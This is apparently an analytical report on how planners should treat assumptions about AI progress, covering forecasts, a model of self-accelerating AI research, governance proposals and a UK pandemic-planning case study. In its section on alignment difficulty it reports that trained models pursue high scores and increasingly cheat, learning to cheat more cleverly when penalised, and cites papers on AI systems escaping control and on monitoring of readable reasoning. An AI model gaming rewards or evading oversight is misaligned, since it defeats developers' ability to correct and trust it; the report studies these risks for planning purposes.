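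Planners also need to check which version of an assumption they are using. People often agree on the weak claim that there will be some further progress, then plan around the strong claim that progress will continue at its present rate. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. If that doubled every four months, the best model in February 2030 would have a time horizon of about 49,000 hours, or nearly 25 working years, but a time horizon of 13 hours would satisfy the weak claim. A developer buying monitoring for month-long AI projects in 2027 is relying on the strong claim, which is not agreed.

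### How robust the evidence is

Sarma and colleagues rate the robustness of six signals that people use to judge how soon AGI might arrive. They give a high rating to capital investment, trends in computing power, and the shift of forecasts towards earlier dates. They give a medium rating to the continuation of scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it. Predictions of specific dates and forecasts of economic impact get a low rating.

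The ratings measure how consistent and independent each signal is, not how accurately it predicts a date. Investment rates highly because there is solid evidence of heavy spending, and so of the industry's belief in near-term progress. That belief could still be wrong, and Sarma and colleagues point out that markets can produce bubbles. They also describe computing power as necessary but not sufficient for more capable AI.

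RAND's ratings roughly match the three kinds of assumption, although RAND did not design them to sort assumptions. Highly rated signals can support agreed assumptions, such as "developers will have more computing power in two years than they have now". Scaling laws may continue to hold, or they may break down, for example if developers change their training methods, so planners may need an alternative assumption for each case. Dates are better given as ranges.

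The three highly rated signals are less independent than their separate ratings suggest. Investment pays for computing power, and forecasters look at both when they revise their dates. Forecasts can in turn attract investment. Sarma and colleagues compare this to Moore's Law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a target for the whole industry. They also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors. A planner should therefore not count the three signals as separate confirmations.

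Forecasters have shifted towards earlier dates, but that shift could also reverse. In late 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, moved his own estimate from about 2027 to about 2030. Sarma and colleagues consider this change small compared with the shift since five years earlier, when medians of 2050 or later were common. This supports the assumption that AGI in the 2030s is plausible enough to prepare for, but not that forecasts will keep moving earlier.

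### What two opposing camps accept

*AI 2027* describes AI systems that automate AI research and soon far exceed human abilities. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expects AI to change the economy gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Both came out in April 2025. That July, authors from both sides attended a workshop where participants spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none.

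The two groups then listed 11 points of agreement in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), published by the magazine Asterisk. They use "strong AGI" to mean AI systems that can learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and that can do virtually everything people can do, but faster and more cheaply.

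| Both sides accept | Remaining disagreement |
|---|---|
| Before strong AGI, AI is a normal technology that spreads gradually and speeds up research, though not dramatically | The *AI 2027* authors think this could stop being true somewhat before strong AGI |
| Strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it came within the next decade | Whether it will come that soon |
| AI systems will soon match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks | How far benchmark scores carry over to real work |
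| In 2029 AI may still fail at simple tasks such as booking a flight, and strong AGI will probably not have arrived before then | Whether these flaws will last five to ten years or much longer |
| AI will be at least as important as the internet | Whether something far more important will quickly follow |
| Alignment, or training AI to behave as people intend, is unsolved and should not be the only defence | Whether other controls would work on strong AGI |
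| Today's AI must not have autonomous control of critical systems | The *AI 2027* authors might allow it later, after rigorous proof of safety |
| Transparency, independent audits and reporting are beneficial | None stated |
| Governments need the expertise to follow AI development | None stated |
| The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | None stated |
| A secret, rapid rise in AI capabilities would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it | Whether a rapid rise is likely |

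Each side could accept every point on this list for its own reasons, so nobody had to compromise on a date to sign the joint statement. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Kapoor explain why it is hard to find a "middle ground" with *AI 2027*.

An assumption that both sides accept for different reasons can still be a poor one to use in every scenario. One example is the assumption that strong AGI will not arrive before 2029. Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan accept it because they do not expect strong AGI any time soon. Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, agree "only barely". When they signed, their median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035 respectively. A median of 2030 leaves a substantial chance of arrival before 2029, so the two sides agree only that such an early arrival is less likely than not. A planner who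 treated the assumption as true in every scenario would exclude a future that Kokotajlo takes seriously, so the arrival date should stay a range.

The first point has a different weakness because it lacks a number. Both sides expect AI to speed up research "but not dramatically so", and readers could disagree about whether the doubled pace that METR later estimated at Anthropic counts as dramatic. Planners who want to share this assumption would first have to choose a threshold so that they could tell when it had failed.

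Most of the last six points are recommendations, which are closer to robust actions than to assumptions about AI development. Both sides favour independent audits, for example, because audits would be useful whichever side is right. Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend that governments build technical expertise and the capacity to evaluate AI systems, whatever they believe about timelines.

The statement also covers only two camps, both made up of people who study AI closely. It does not cover, for example, a minister who thinks audits burden companies for no benefit. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) instead argues that humanity needs two things to benefit from AI: a way for people and AI to coexist that leaves people with meaningful agency, and a global security architecture stable enough to let them build it. Those are conditions for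 a good outcome, so planners should not assume that either will exist.

### What governance proposals share

Planners can also look for agreed assumptions in policy documents from groups with different interests. Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance at the Frontier*, did this for five American proposals. Their lead author is Mina Narayanan of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, not Arvind Narayanan. The proposals, all from 2023 and 2024, were:

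- OpenAI's account of how it manages risks from its most advanced models
- *Zero Trust AI Governance*, by three civil society groups, including the AI Now Institute
- *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by 24 scholars
- SB-1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed
- a framework by four US senators for reducing extreme risks

The CSET researchers asked four questions about each proposal: why govern, what to govern, who governs and how. They then compared the answers to identify the proposal's assumptions, which they define as conditions that must be true for it to work. Comparing "who" with "how" shows whether the people a proposal relies on exist and can do the job. SB-1047, for example, would have required developers to hire outside auditors, so it assumed that there were competent auditors with enough access. Comparing "how" with "why" and "what" shows whether the tools would achieve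 the goals. The "why" also shows a proposal's assumptions about which risks are important and who should have the main oversight role.

They counted an assumption as shared if at least two of the five proposals contained it.

| Assumption | Proposals containing it |
|---|---|
| Safety and risk-management standards are necessary | 5 |
| Developers, users and governments need to share information | 5 |
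| Disclosures by AI companies are useful | 5 |
| Government has the skilled staff and capacity for technical work | 4 |
| Outside auditors exist and can audit AI systems | 4 |
| Developers can put general guidance into practice | 4 |
| Identifying and tracking risks before they cause harm is effective | 4 |
| Incident-reporting frameworks are necessary | 3 |
| Preventing model theft, watermarking AI output, tracing harms to AI and monitoring the use of computing power are effective | 2 or 3 each |

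The proposals overlap most on the need for skilled people and workable processes, and least on which techniques reduce risk. Narayanan and colleagues see the low overlap on techniques as a lack of consensus. It is weak evidence of disagreement, though, because they also explain that a proposal may lack an assumption because it doesn't address the subject. The civil society groups, for example, concentrated on consumer protection and civil rights. Some assumptions appeared in only one proposal, such as SB-1047's assumption that developers could shut a model down completely.

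An assumption shared by several proposals in this study can easily be false. A planner who counts the proposals that share it learns only how many would fail without it. Four proposals depend on outside auditors, but Narayanan and colleagues cite research that found serious obstacles to auditing, including auditors who lack independence and poorly defined standards. OpenAI's proposal assigned work to its Superalignment team, which has since disbanded.

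For this reason, Narayanan and colleagues advise policymakers to analyse shared assumptions and, "when appropriate", to invest in them. For example, a government could fund channels for sharing information, which would help whichever proposal it later adopted. In Assumption-Based Planning, this is a shaping action. Narayanan and colleagues also warn that several policies could overload the same few auditors. Until someone has checked that there are enough auditors, planners should not treat their availability as agreed.

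The proposals rarely discussed the order of their measures, so the study leaves out the question of when to govern, which matters to anyone working from a forecast. Each proposal therefore also depends on its measures being ready before they are needed, which a short takeoff could prevent. The sample is small and entirely American. The threshold of two out of five is also low, and Narayanan and colleagues suggest raising it for larger sets.

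### How influenza planning failed

British pandemic planning shows how a well-supported assumption can still lead to a bad plan. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) write in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that influenza topped the UK risk register from 2008 to 2020, and that preparations failed to anticipate the asymptomatic transmission of COVID-19. Hallett (2024), who chairs the official UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded in its first report, *Module 1 report*, that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Hallett also confirms the ranking. The government's risk assessments had consistently ranked pandemic influenza as the most significant civil emergency risk since 2005, three years before it began publishing the register.

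Her evidence supports the claim about asymptomatic spread less strongly. Her table of past outbreaks records widespread asymptomatic infection in the influenza pandemics from 1918 to 2009, so planners who studied influenza had reason to expect it. The table records none on that scale for SARS, which is caused by another coronavirus and spread to several countries in 2002 and 2003. The health department based its worst-case scenario for new infectious diseases other than influenza on SARS alone. In 2019 that scenario had 200 deaths and assumed that basic contact tracing would control the outbreak, while the influenza scenario had 820,000 deaths. No scenario covered a pandemic of a disease other than influenza.

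The assumption that influenza was the greatest pandemic risk would have passed most of the tests. Experts throughout the Western world accepted it, and Hallett still does. The mistake was to go further and assume that a plan for influenza would be good enough for any pandemic. The evidence for that was poor. The government's expert committee had said it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of a new disease beyond an event like SARS, but the risk assessments did not reflect that caution.

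The plan contained two other assumptions that nobody had tested properly. Planners assumed that widespread illness and death were inevitable, so they prepared to cope with them and gave little thought to stopping the spread, and the country had no testing and tracing system that it could expand. The risk assessments also stated repeatedly between 2008 and 2019 that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. The inquiry asked for it but never received it, and Hallett is not satisfied that it ever existed.

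Hallett accepts that nobody could reasonably have expected the UK to be fully prepared for an unknown disease on this scale, and the official in charge of the risk assessments told Hallett that she had too few staff to plan for several pandemic scenarios. But Hallett rejects the idea that the pandemic was unforeseeable, because SARS and MERS had already shown what coronaviruses could do. AI planners could repeat the error if they agreed that human misuse was the most likely early danger and then assumed that defences against misuse would also stop AI systems acting on their own.

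### Shared blind spots

The influenza case supports the objection that agreed assumptions may only be shared blind spots. Hallett found that "groupthink" often undermined the advice to ministers and that advisers were not free enough to dissent. Mengesha and colleagues report that 12 of the 15 national scenarios US emergency planners used in the mid-2000s involved terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities the government thought it needed. Asking more people from the same group whether they agreed would not have exposed either problem.

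Planners can give every agreed assumption a signpost, meaning an observation that would prompt them to reconsider it. For continued AI progress, the signpost might be a sharp fall in spending on data centres or a year without improvement on privately held tests. Mengesha and colleagues want governments to revisit their scenarios whenever monitored conditions cross signposts agreed in advance.

This reply is only partly convincing, because people can notice a signpost without acting on it. MERS appeared in 2012 and caused a major outbreak in South Korea in 2015, yet the UK's 2019 assessment kept much the same two disease scenarios. Sarma and colleagues observe that AI systems have passed professional examinations and quickly mastered benchmarks meant to last for years, but that no single milestone has caused a dramatic change in policy. A signpost is therefore useful only if a named person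 has to reopen the assumption when it appears.

Planners also can't set a signpost for an assumption that nobody has noticed. Outsiders may find some of these, and Hallett recommends regular challenges from external "red teams" and a full reassessment of emergency strategy at least every three years. Three years would be too long for many AI plans, since a time horizon that doubles every four months grows by a factor of 512 in that time. Red teams can share the planners' blind spots if they come from the same small community.

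As a further safeguard, planners can keep one extra scenario in which an agreed assumption fails, much like Shell's phantom scenarios. For AI, the obvious candidate is a long period of stagnation, which Sarma and colleagues do not develop in detail. If the safety plan still works in that scenario, it does not depend on continued progress, and planners can stop arguing about that assumption. If the plan fails, the assumption needs a signpost and a hedging action, even though everyone agrees with it.

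## Assumptions that need separate alternatives

When people disagree about how AI will develop, planners can sometimes find a weaker claim that both sides accept, but on some questions that claim is useless. Nearly everyone would accept that AI will speed up AI research somewhat, but a government can't work out from this whether it has one year to respond or ten. The same problem arises over whether developers will keep using present methods and how hard it will be to align AI.

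### When to split an assumption

A disagreement needs separate scenarios if the possibilities work by different mechanisms, reverse the ranking of plans, and have no midpoint that describes a future that could happen. Like the tests for agreed assumptions, these three tests are a working tool, not an established checklist.

Suppose two governments are negotiating a treaty that would ban training runs above a certain size. If they sign, inspectors will limit the pace of development. Otherwise, competition will drive it. A company that has spent heavily on proving compliance will be ahead of its rivals if the treaty is signed and behind them if it isn't. A planner who gives the treaty a 50 percent chance needs a separate plan for each outcome, because neither government has offered a halfway version.

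The ranking of plans is the most important test, because planners build scenarios to compare plans. A quantity can pass it and fail the other two. The developer in the earlier example, who needed automated monitoring by May 2027, had to split the range of doubling times at four months, but AI development doesn't work differently on either side of that value. Each half is still a range, and the dividing line will move if the deadline changes. A division between possibilities with different mechanisms still holds when the plan changes.

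### A model of self-accelerating research

Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI software, using a fixed stock of chips. Software efficiency here means how much AI work a company gets from a given amount of computing power. Each improvement in efficiency lets the company run more AI researchers on the same chips, but the next improvement takes more work because the company has already found the easier ones.

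Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. For efficiency to double once, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the last. The AI workforce supplying that effort is now twice as productive. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

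| r | Growth in efficiency after one year | After two years | After three years | Time taken by the tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.6-fold | 9.5-fold | 21-fold | 28.5 months |
| 1 | 4-fold | 16-fold | 64-fold | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 4.4-fold | 31-fold | 590-fold | 2.1 months |

At *r* = 1.2, each doubling takes 11 percent less time than the last, and all of them together, including the first, would take about 55 months. Physical limits would stop this acceleration before then. At *r* = 0.8, each doubling takes 19 percent longer than the last, and progress gradually slows.

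Although *r* is continuous, it produces two kinds of future. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, because the growing AI workforce more than offsets the rising difficulty of research, and slows if *r* is below 1. The pace stays constant only if *r* is exactly 1. How plans rank can also depend on which case holds. If progress is slowing, waiting to legislate until the danger is visible leads to better-informed rules. If it is accelerating, a law that takes three years to pass will apply to systems whose software is hundreds of times more efficient than when work on the law began. The two cases would be hard to tell apart in the first year, because current measurements could not easily distinguish 3.6-fold growth from 4.4-fold growth.

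The 55-month limit also depends on how fast a company can find an improvement, build it into a new system and put that system to work. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord shows that growth cannot become infinite in a finite time unless the length of this cycle shrinks towards zero. Even if each cycle takes at least a few weeks, growth can still be faster than exponential. This weakens the most extreme version of the model but leaves the two alternatives in place, because a parliament could act too late in either kind of rapid growth.

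### Measuring the loop

Nine economists tested a more general version of this model. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human staff and chips. It requires

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to software efficiency > 1.

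Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1 percent change in another. The return to research corresponds to *r*. The simple model assumes that the other two factors multiply to one, so doubling software efficiency doubles research effort.

Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both been roughly tripling each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Their estimates imply that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double research effort, or raise it by about 15 percent per point.

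They roughly estimate the actual gain at 9 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in early 2025, when AI gave engineers little measurable help. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Cunningham and colleagues think that figure is very likely too high, but also that the gain per point is rising. At 9 percent, the three factors multiply to a little under 0.6. If chips and staff stopped growing, each doubling would then take about 35 percent longer than the last.

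This result depends heavily on the inputs. Estimates of growth in software efficiency range from 1.5-fold a year, for the first stage of training at small scale, to tenfold for the whole process. If research inputs triple each year, these estimates imply a return to research between 0.4 and 2.1. At the top of that range, the threshold falls to about 7 percent per point, and the loop would already be sustaining itself. But if AI has only doubled engineers' productivity, the upper end of what a METR survey of technical workers found, the gain is about 4 percent per point, which is below the threshold for every return in that range. The calibration helps identify what to measure, but it is too uncertain for a planner to drop either alternative.

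### Whether chips are a bottleneck

The most common objection to the simple model is that research needs experiments, and experiments need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs and the other 90 percent to experiments. If a million AI researchers had to share the same chips, most of them would be waiting. Each further gain in capability would then add less research effort, and the product of the three factors would fall.

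How much it would fall depends on whether clever researchers can learn as much from fewer or smaller experiments. Two of the nine economists, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, tried to measure this in 2025 from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power, but the results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a direct test in which a company randomly varies how much labour and computing power its research teams get, though they note that it would be expensive.

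Chips may also limit the gains from better algorithms. Much of the past progress in algorithms has helped mainly in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version of this limit, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either software efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. A company with 10 units of compute could then never exceed a capability of 100, however good its algorithms became. The evidence that scale matters is fairly strong, but nobody has shown that the limit is this strict.

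AI may also speed up only some parts of the work. If training has two steps that each use half the computing power, and AI cuts the computing power for one of them to almost nothing, total efficiency only doubles. Progress would surge and then stall until AI could improve the other step. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a different model with a similar result, in which rising research difficulty can end a period of self-amplification.

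Planners therefore need a third alternative, a burst of rapid progress that then stalls. It differs from steady slowing because AI could become dangerous during the burst, and from sustained acceleration because governments that got through the burst safely would have time to recover. A one-year pause in development could work well in this future but fail if acceleration resumed as soon as the pause ended.

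In a July 2026 research note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham wrote that they did not find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming and could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. Other feedback loops could also loosen the limit on chips, since more capable AI earns more revenue, which companies can spend on more chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats the software loop as one of several. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower, so those loops matter more for plans that cover many years.

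### The evidence in 2026

In September, Alan Chan and many co-authors argued that governments should prepare for an intelligence explosion, in which years of AI progress happen in months or less. His co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of their paper, only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, and automation could add the equivalent of millions more. Their proposals include auditors inside AI companies, a limit on how fast capabilities grow, and the ability to shut down high-stakes experiments.

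The summary describes preliminary evidence that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report, reports that Chan and his co-authors accept that these obstacles and hardware limits could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion. Some of them see unpublished company data, which is a reason to take their concern seriously, but the case for preparing does not depend on the explosion being likely. Part of their evidence is Anthropic's figure for the share of its research that AI completes with only high-level supervision, which is weak evidence about *r*. A company could automate a quarter of its research and speed up very little if the other three quarters still limited its overall progress.

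Direct measurements of acceleration have changed quickly. In September, Anthropic still found no sustained twofold acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the safety document for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. About six weeks later, METR estimated that it was roughly twofold. Much of the change came from including models that Anthropic had not released. According to Mowshowitz, the results for public models alone could be read as a single jump in the spring of 2026 followed by a return to the old rate of progress. He also reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis.

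Progress at twice the old speed is compatible with every alternative. The AI companies were also adding chips and staff. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* points out that progress can be rapid without being self-amplifying, and that it can be self-amplifying before anyone can see it accelerate. To tell the alternatives apart, researchers need to know how much progress remains after they account for the growth in outside inputs. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask companies to publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. They found no data on the last of these.

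The strongest evidence on the other side is the gap between benchmarks and real work, which Naam finds in data from both Google and OpenAI. The OpenAI data bear directly on the software loop because they are about research tasks. Evidence about only sales or management would count for less, since the loop needs AI to be good only at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues call this narrow acceleration and consider it more likely in the near term than broad acceleration. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, because Anthropic has published less detail, and METR's estimate covers only Anthropic, so Naam and METR could both be right about the companies they describe.

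The loop could also succeed but produce less than planners fear. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that automating AI research is not enough to produce superintelligence across all domains. If Reed is right, planners should expect systems that are extraordinary at mathematics and coding well before they can run a company or a military campaign. Planners would still need to protect computer networks just as urgently, but they could prepare for mass unemployment later.

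The 2026 evidence as a whole is strong enough that a scenario set should include self-acceleration, but it does not justify building every scenario around it. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* similarly concludes that there is not enough evidence to forecast how automated AI research will develop.

### Whether present methods continue

The model of self-acceleration does not specify what kind of AI the research produces. Sarma and colleagues use the term "capability crux" for the question of whether scaling up current approaches is enough. There are three possibilities: present methods keep improving, they stall, or something else replaces them. Google DeepMind bases its safety plan on the first and gives reasons for doing so.

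The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, describes what must continue for AI to keep improving at its recent pace. Each year, computing power for training has grown four- to fivefold and algorithms have become about three times more efficient, for a combined 12- to 15-fold gain. Rising investment has paid for this growth, and new training techniques, such as teaching models to reason at length before they answer, have added to it. CFG stresses that scaling laws are observations, not laws of nature, so progress could plateau if data, chips, money or ideas run short. Politics could also cause a shortage. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects that local opposition stopped in the first three months of 2026.

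A shortage of one input would not necessarily cause a stall. If computing power stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same pace, the annual gain would fall from at least 12-fold to threefold, or from about 3.6 doublings a year to 1.6. Planners can represent that drop with a slower growth rate. They need a separate scenario only if progress nearly stops. In that case, a developer could spend five years studying one generation of models and still be studying the most capable systems in use.

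Replacement works differently and can reverse the ranking of plans even if the overall pace stays the same. Suppose a government requires safety tests for any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. This rule works while capability depends on large training runs. If a new method reached the same capability with a hundredth of the computing power, dangerous models would fall below the threshold, and a rule based on what models can do would have been better.

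Whether a new technique counts as an improvement to present methods or a replacement for them depends on the safety plan. Many developers monitor AI agents by reading the reasoning that models write out before they act. If a new technique made models reason in a form that nobody could read, most engineers might call it an improvement, but planners who rely on this monitoring would need to treat it as a replacement. Planners can tell the two apart by asking which of their safety tools would stop working.

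These alternatives also interact with self-acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI system built to raise benchmark scores might discover algorithms that learn from very little data and keep learning while in use. Rapid automated research would then make replacement more likely, so planners should not treat the two questions as independent when combining them into scenarios, a step called morphological analysis.

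### How hard alignment is

The 2023 Anthropic essay *Core Views on AI Safety* describes three cases for how difficult alignment could be. In the optimistic case, methods available at the time, such as training models on human ratings of their answers, are largely sufficient, and the main dangers are misuse and the social effects of automation. In the intermediate case, catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic case, nobody can reliably control a system much more capable than people.

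Each case favoured a different plan. In the first, Anthropic would speed up beneficial uses of AI. In the second, it would concentrate on safety research. In the third, it would gather evidence that safety methods do not work and try to persuade the world to stop. The essay also warned that a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems existed, so good behaviour by today's models cannot establish which case is true.

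Anthropic's staff have not adopted the optimistic case in later statements. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, argued in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that current models were fairly well aligned but that researchers had yet to face the hardest part, overseeing systems smarter than themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Clark co-wrote in 2026, warns that full self-improvement might increase the risk of humans losing control. The September paper that Clark signed goes further, describing superintelligent systems escaping control irreversibly.

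Paul Christiano, who co-invented training on human ratings and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, is more alarmed. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) says that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and he thinks none of the available fixes is reliable yet. This is good evidence against the optimistic case, but it does not distinguish the intermediate case from the pessimistic one, because an unsolved problem may still be solvable. Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. That estimate depends on how people behave as well as on how hard alignment is.

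The optimistic and pessimistic cases pass all three tests for alternatives. The intermediate case is less distinct because it covers everything from one year of further research to several decades, and its danger depends on whether that research can be finished in time. If alignment needs five more years of work and a short takeoff begins in two, a developer who keeps going faces much the same danger as in the pessimistic case, even though the problem has a solution. But a pause would help in the intermediate case, which is a reason to keep the two separate. Automated researchers might do the five years of work faster, but people would have to check the results and rely on systems whose own alignment was in doubt.

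A planner can therefore use three alternatives for alignment and give the middle one a range for the years of research still needed. The planner has to compare that range with the time available in each AI progress scenario.

### False alternatives

Planners can also divide an assumption into too many alternatives. Even *r* = 1, the boundary in the self-acceleration model, is a poor dividing line between two plans. With a first doubling of six months, software efficiency grows about 60-fold in three years at *r* = 0.99 and about 69-fold at *r* = 1.01. The two cases diverge eventually, but no three-year plan would do well in one and fail in the other. Scenarios built on values such as 0.8 and 1.2 are more useful, as long as planners remember that the true value may lie between them.

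Dates are the most common source of false alternatives. No mechanism separates a "short-timeline" world in which superintelligence arrives in 2027 from a "long-timeline" world in which it arrives in 2040, and it could arrive in any year in between. A developer who tested a security programme against only those two dates might find that it would finish too late for the first and years early for the second. The developer could then miss that, if superintelligence arrived in 2029, finishing six months sooner would determine whether the programme was ready in time.

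Responding to METR's assessment in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of AI fully automating AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, and thinks some people now wrongly treat superintelligence in that year as their baseline. He considers a plan bad if it needs time beyond 2027, and also if it assumes the crucial events happen that year and has no fallback for later dates. His reason is that small differences in acceleration lead to large differences in dates, which is a good reason to test a plan against the whole span of dates.

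A planner who suspects that two alternatives are really points on a range can try to describe the case halfway between them. There is no halfway case between having a treaty and not having one, but a takeoff of 18 months is as easy to imagine as one of 12 or 24. If the halfway case is plausible, the quantity should stay a range, and the planner can mark the points where the preferred plan changes.

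## Assumptions that should stay a range

Arrival dates, growth rates and lead times (the time from deciding to start a safety measure until it works) can usually stay ranges, because a difference of a few months usually changes a plan's schedule but not its contents. Before using a range, planners need to know how forecasters produced it, which event it refers to and what conditions it depends on. Then they have to choose a date within it to prepare for.

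### Surveys, panels and models

A survey series that began in 2016 asks many researchers about "high-level machine intelligence". AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines this as unaided machines accomplishing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents must consider whether this is feasible, not whether anyone adopts it, and assume that science continues without major disruption.

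For the latest round, the organisers invited 19,874 researchers and analysed 1,580 replies, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The researchers answered in December 2024, but the results came out in September 2026, so even the newest survey figures are almost two years old. The sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the venues where the organisers looked for researchers.

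The Forecasting Research Institute returns to the same panel of experts and superforecasters with new questions. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). On Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, people choose which questions to answer. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* suggests that Metaculus forecasters are unusually interested in AI, which may lead them to predict earlier dates.

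The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, calculates dates from a model. It forecasts the "Automated Coder", an AI system so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. One of its three methods extrapolates *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. If uplift is *u* today and the quantity *u* − 1 doubles every *d* months, uplift reaches a target of *U* after

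d × log₂((U − 1) ÷ (u − 1)) months.

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Under these estimates, the Automated Coder would arrive in about 21 months. His rough lower bound for today's uplift is 1.04, from a study that METR, which ran it, thinks was biased downwards. The wait would be about 44 months with that value and about 13 months with 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff. Uncertainty about today's uplift alone therefore produces a range of about two and a half years.

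Forecasters also adjust the model's output by judgement. The full model gave a 70 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90 percent by January 2035. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60 and 80 percent.

The project's other two methods extrapolate time horizons and AI company revenue, and all three methods give similar dates. The AI Futures Project considers this somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate groups would be, because the same people chose the inputs for every method. Lifland had also seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his own estimates for uplift.

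### The latest arrival dates

In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for the Automated Coder, and the group's next update moved its forecasts slightly earlier. The panel's dates come from an April to May survey described in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Where quartiles are available, the table gives them in brackets, with a 25 percent chance of arrival before the first date and a 75 percent chance before the second.

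| Forecast | Event | Condition | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Progress is as fast as technically feasible | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | First "weakly general" AI | None | September 2027 (September 2026 to November 2029) |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | First "general" AI, including robotics | None | November 2030 (March 2028 to October 2036) |
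| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | Science continues undisrupted | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | Most panel members agree that AGI exists | This happens before 2100 | 2050 (2039 to 2065) |

The panel's definition of AGI is demanding. A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

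The panel's question is about a majority opinion, which might form some time after AGI exists. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the panel for using questions about what its members will say instead of what will happen. A commenter replied that researchers often word questions this way to encourage honest answers.

The median of 2050 also assumes that the event happens before 2100, to which the experts gave a median probability of 80 percent. Multiplying the conditional figures by 0.8 gives a 20 percent chance by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. If the chance rises steadily between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50 percent in about 2057. These figures are approximate because the two medians may come from different people, but a planner who treated 2050 as an even bet would overstate the chance by about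 ten percentage points.

The AI Futures Project's condition has a similar effect. Its forecasts exclude government intervention that slows AI down, which the group made explicit only after April. Such intervention would delay the Automated Coder, so the dates are too early as predictions of what will happen. They are still useful for deciding when safeguards must be ready, because safety plans shouldn't rely on a slowdown that no government has agreed to.

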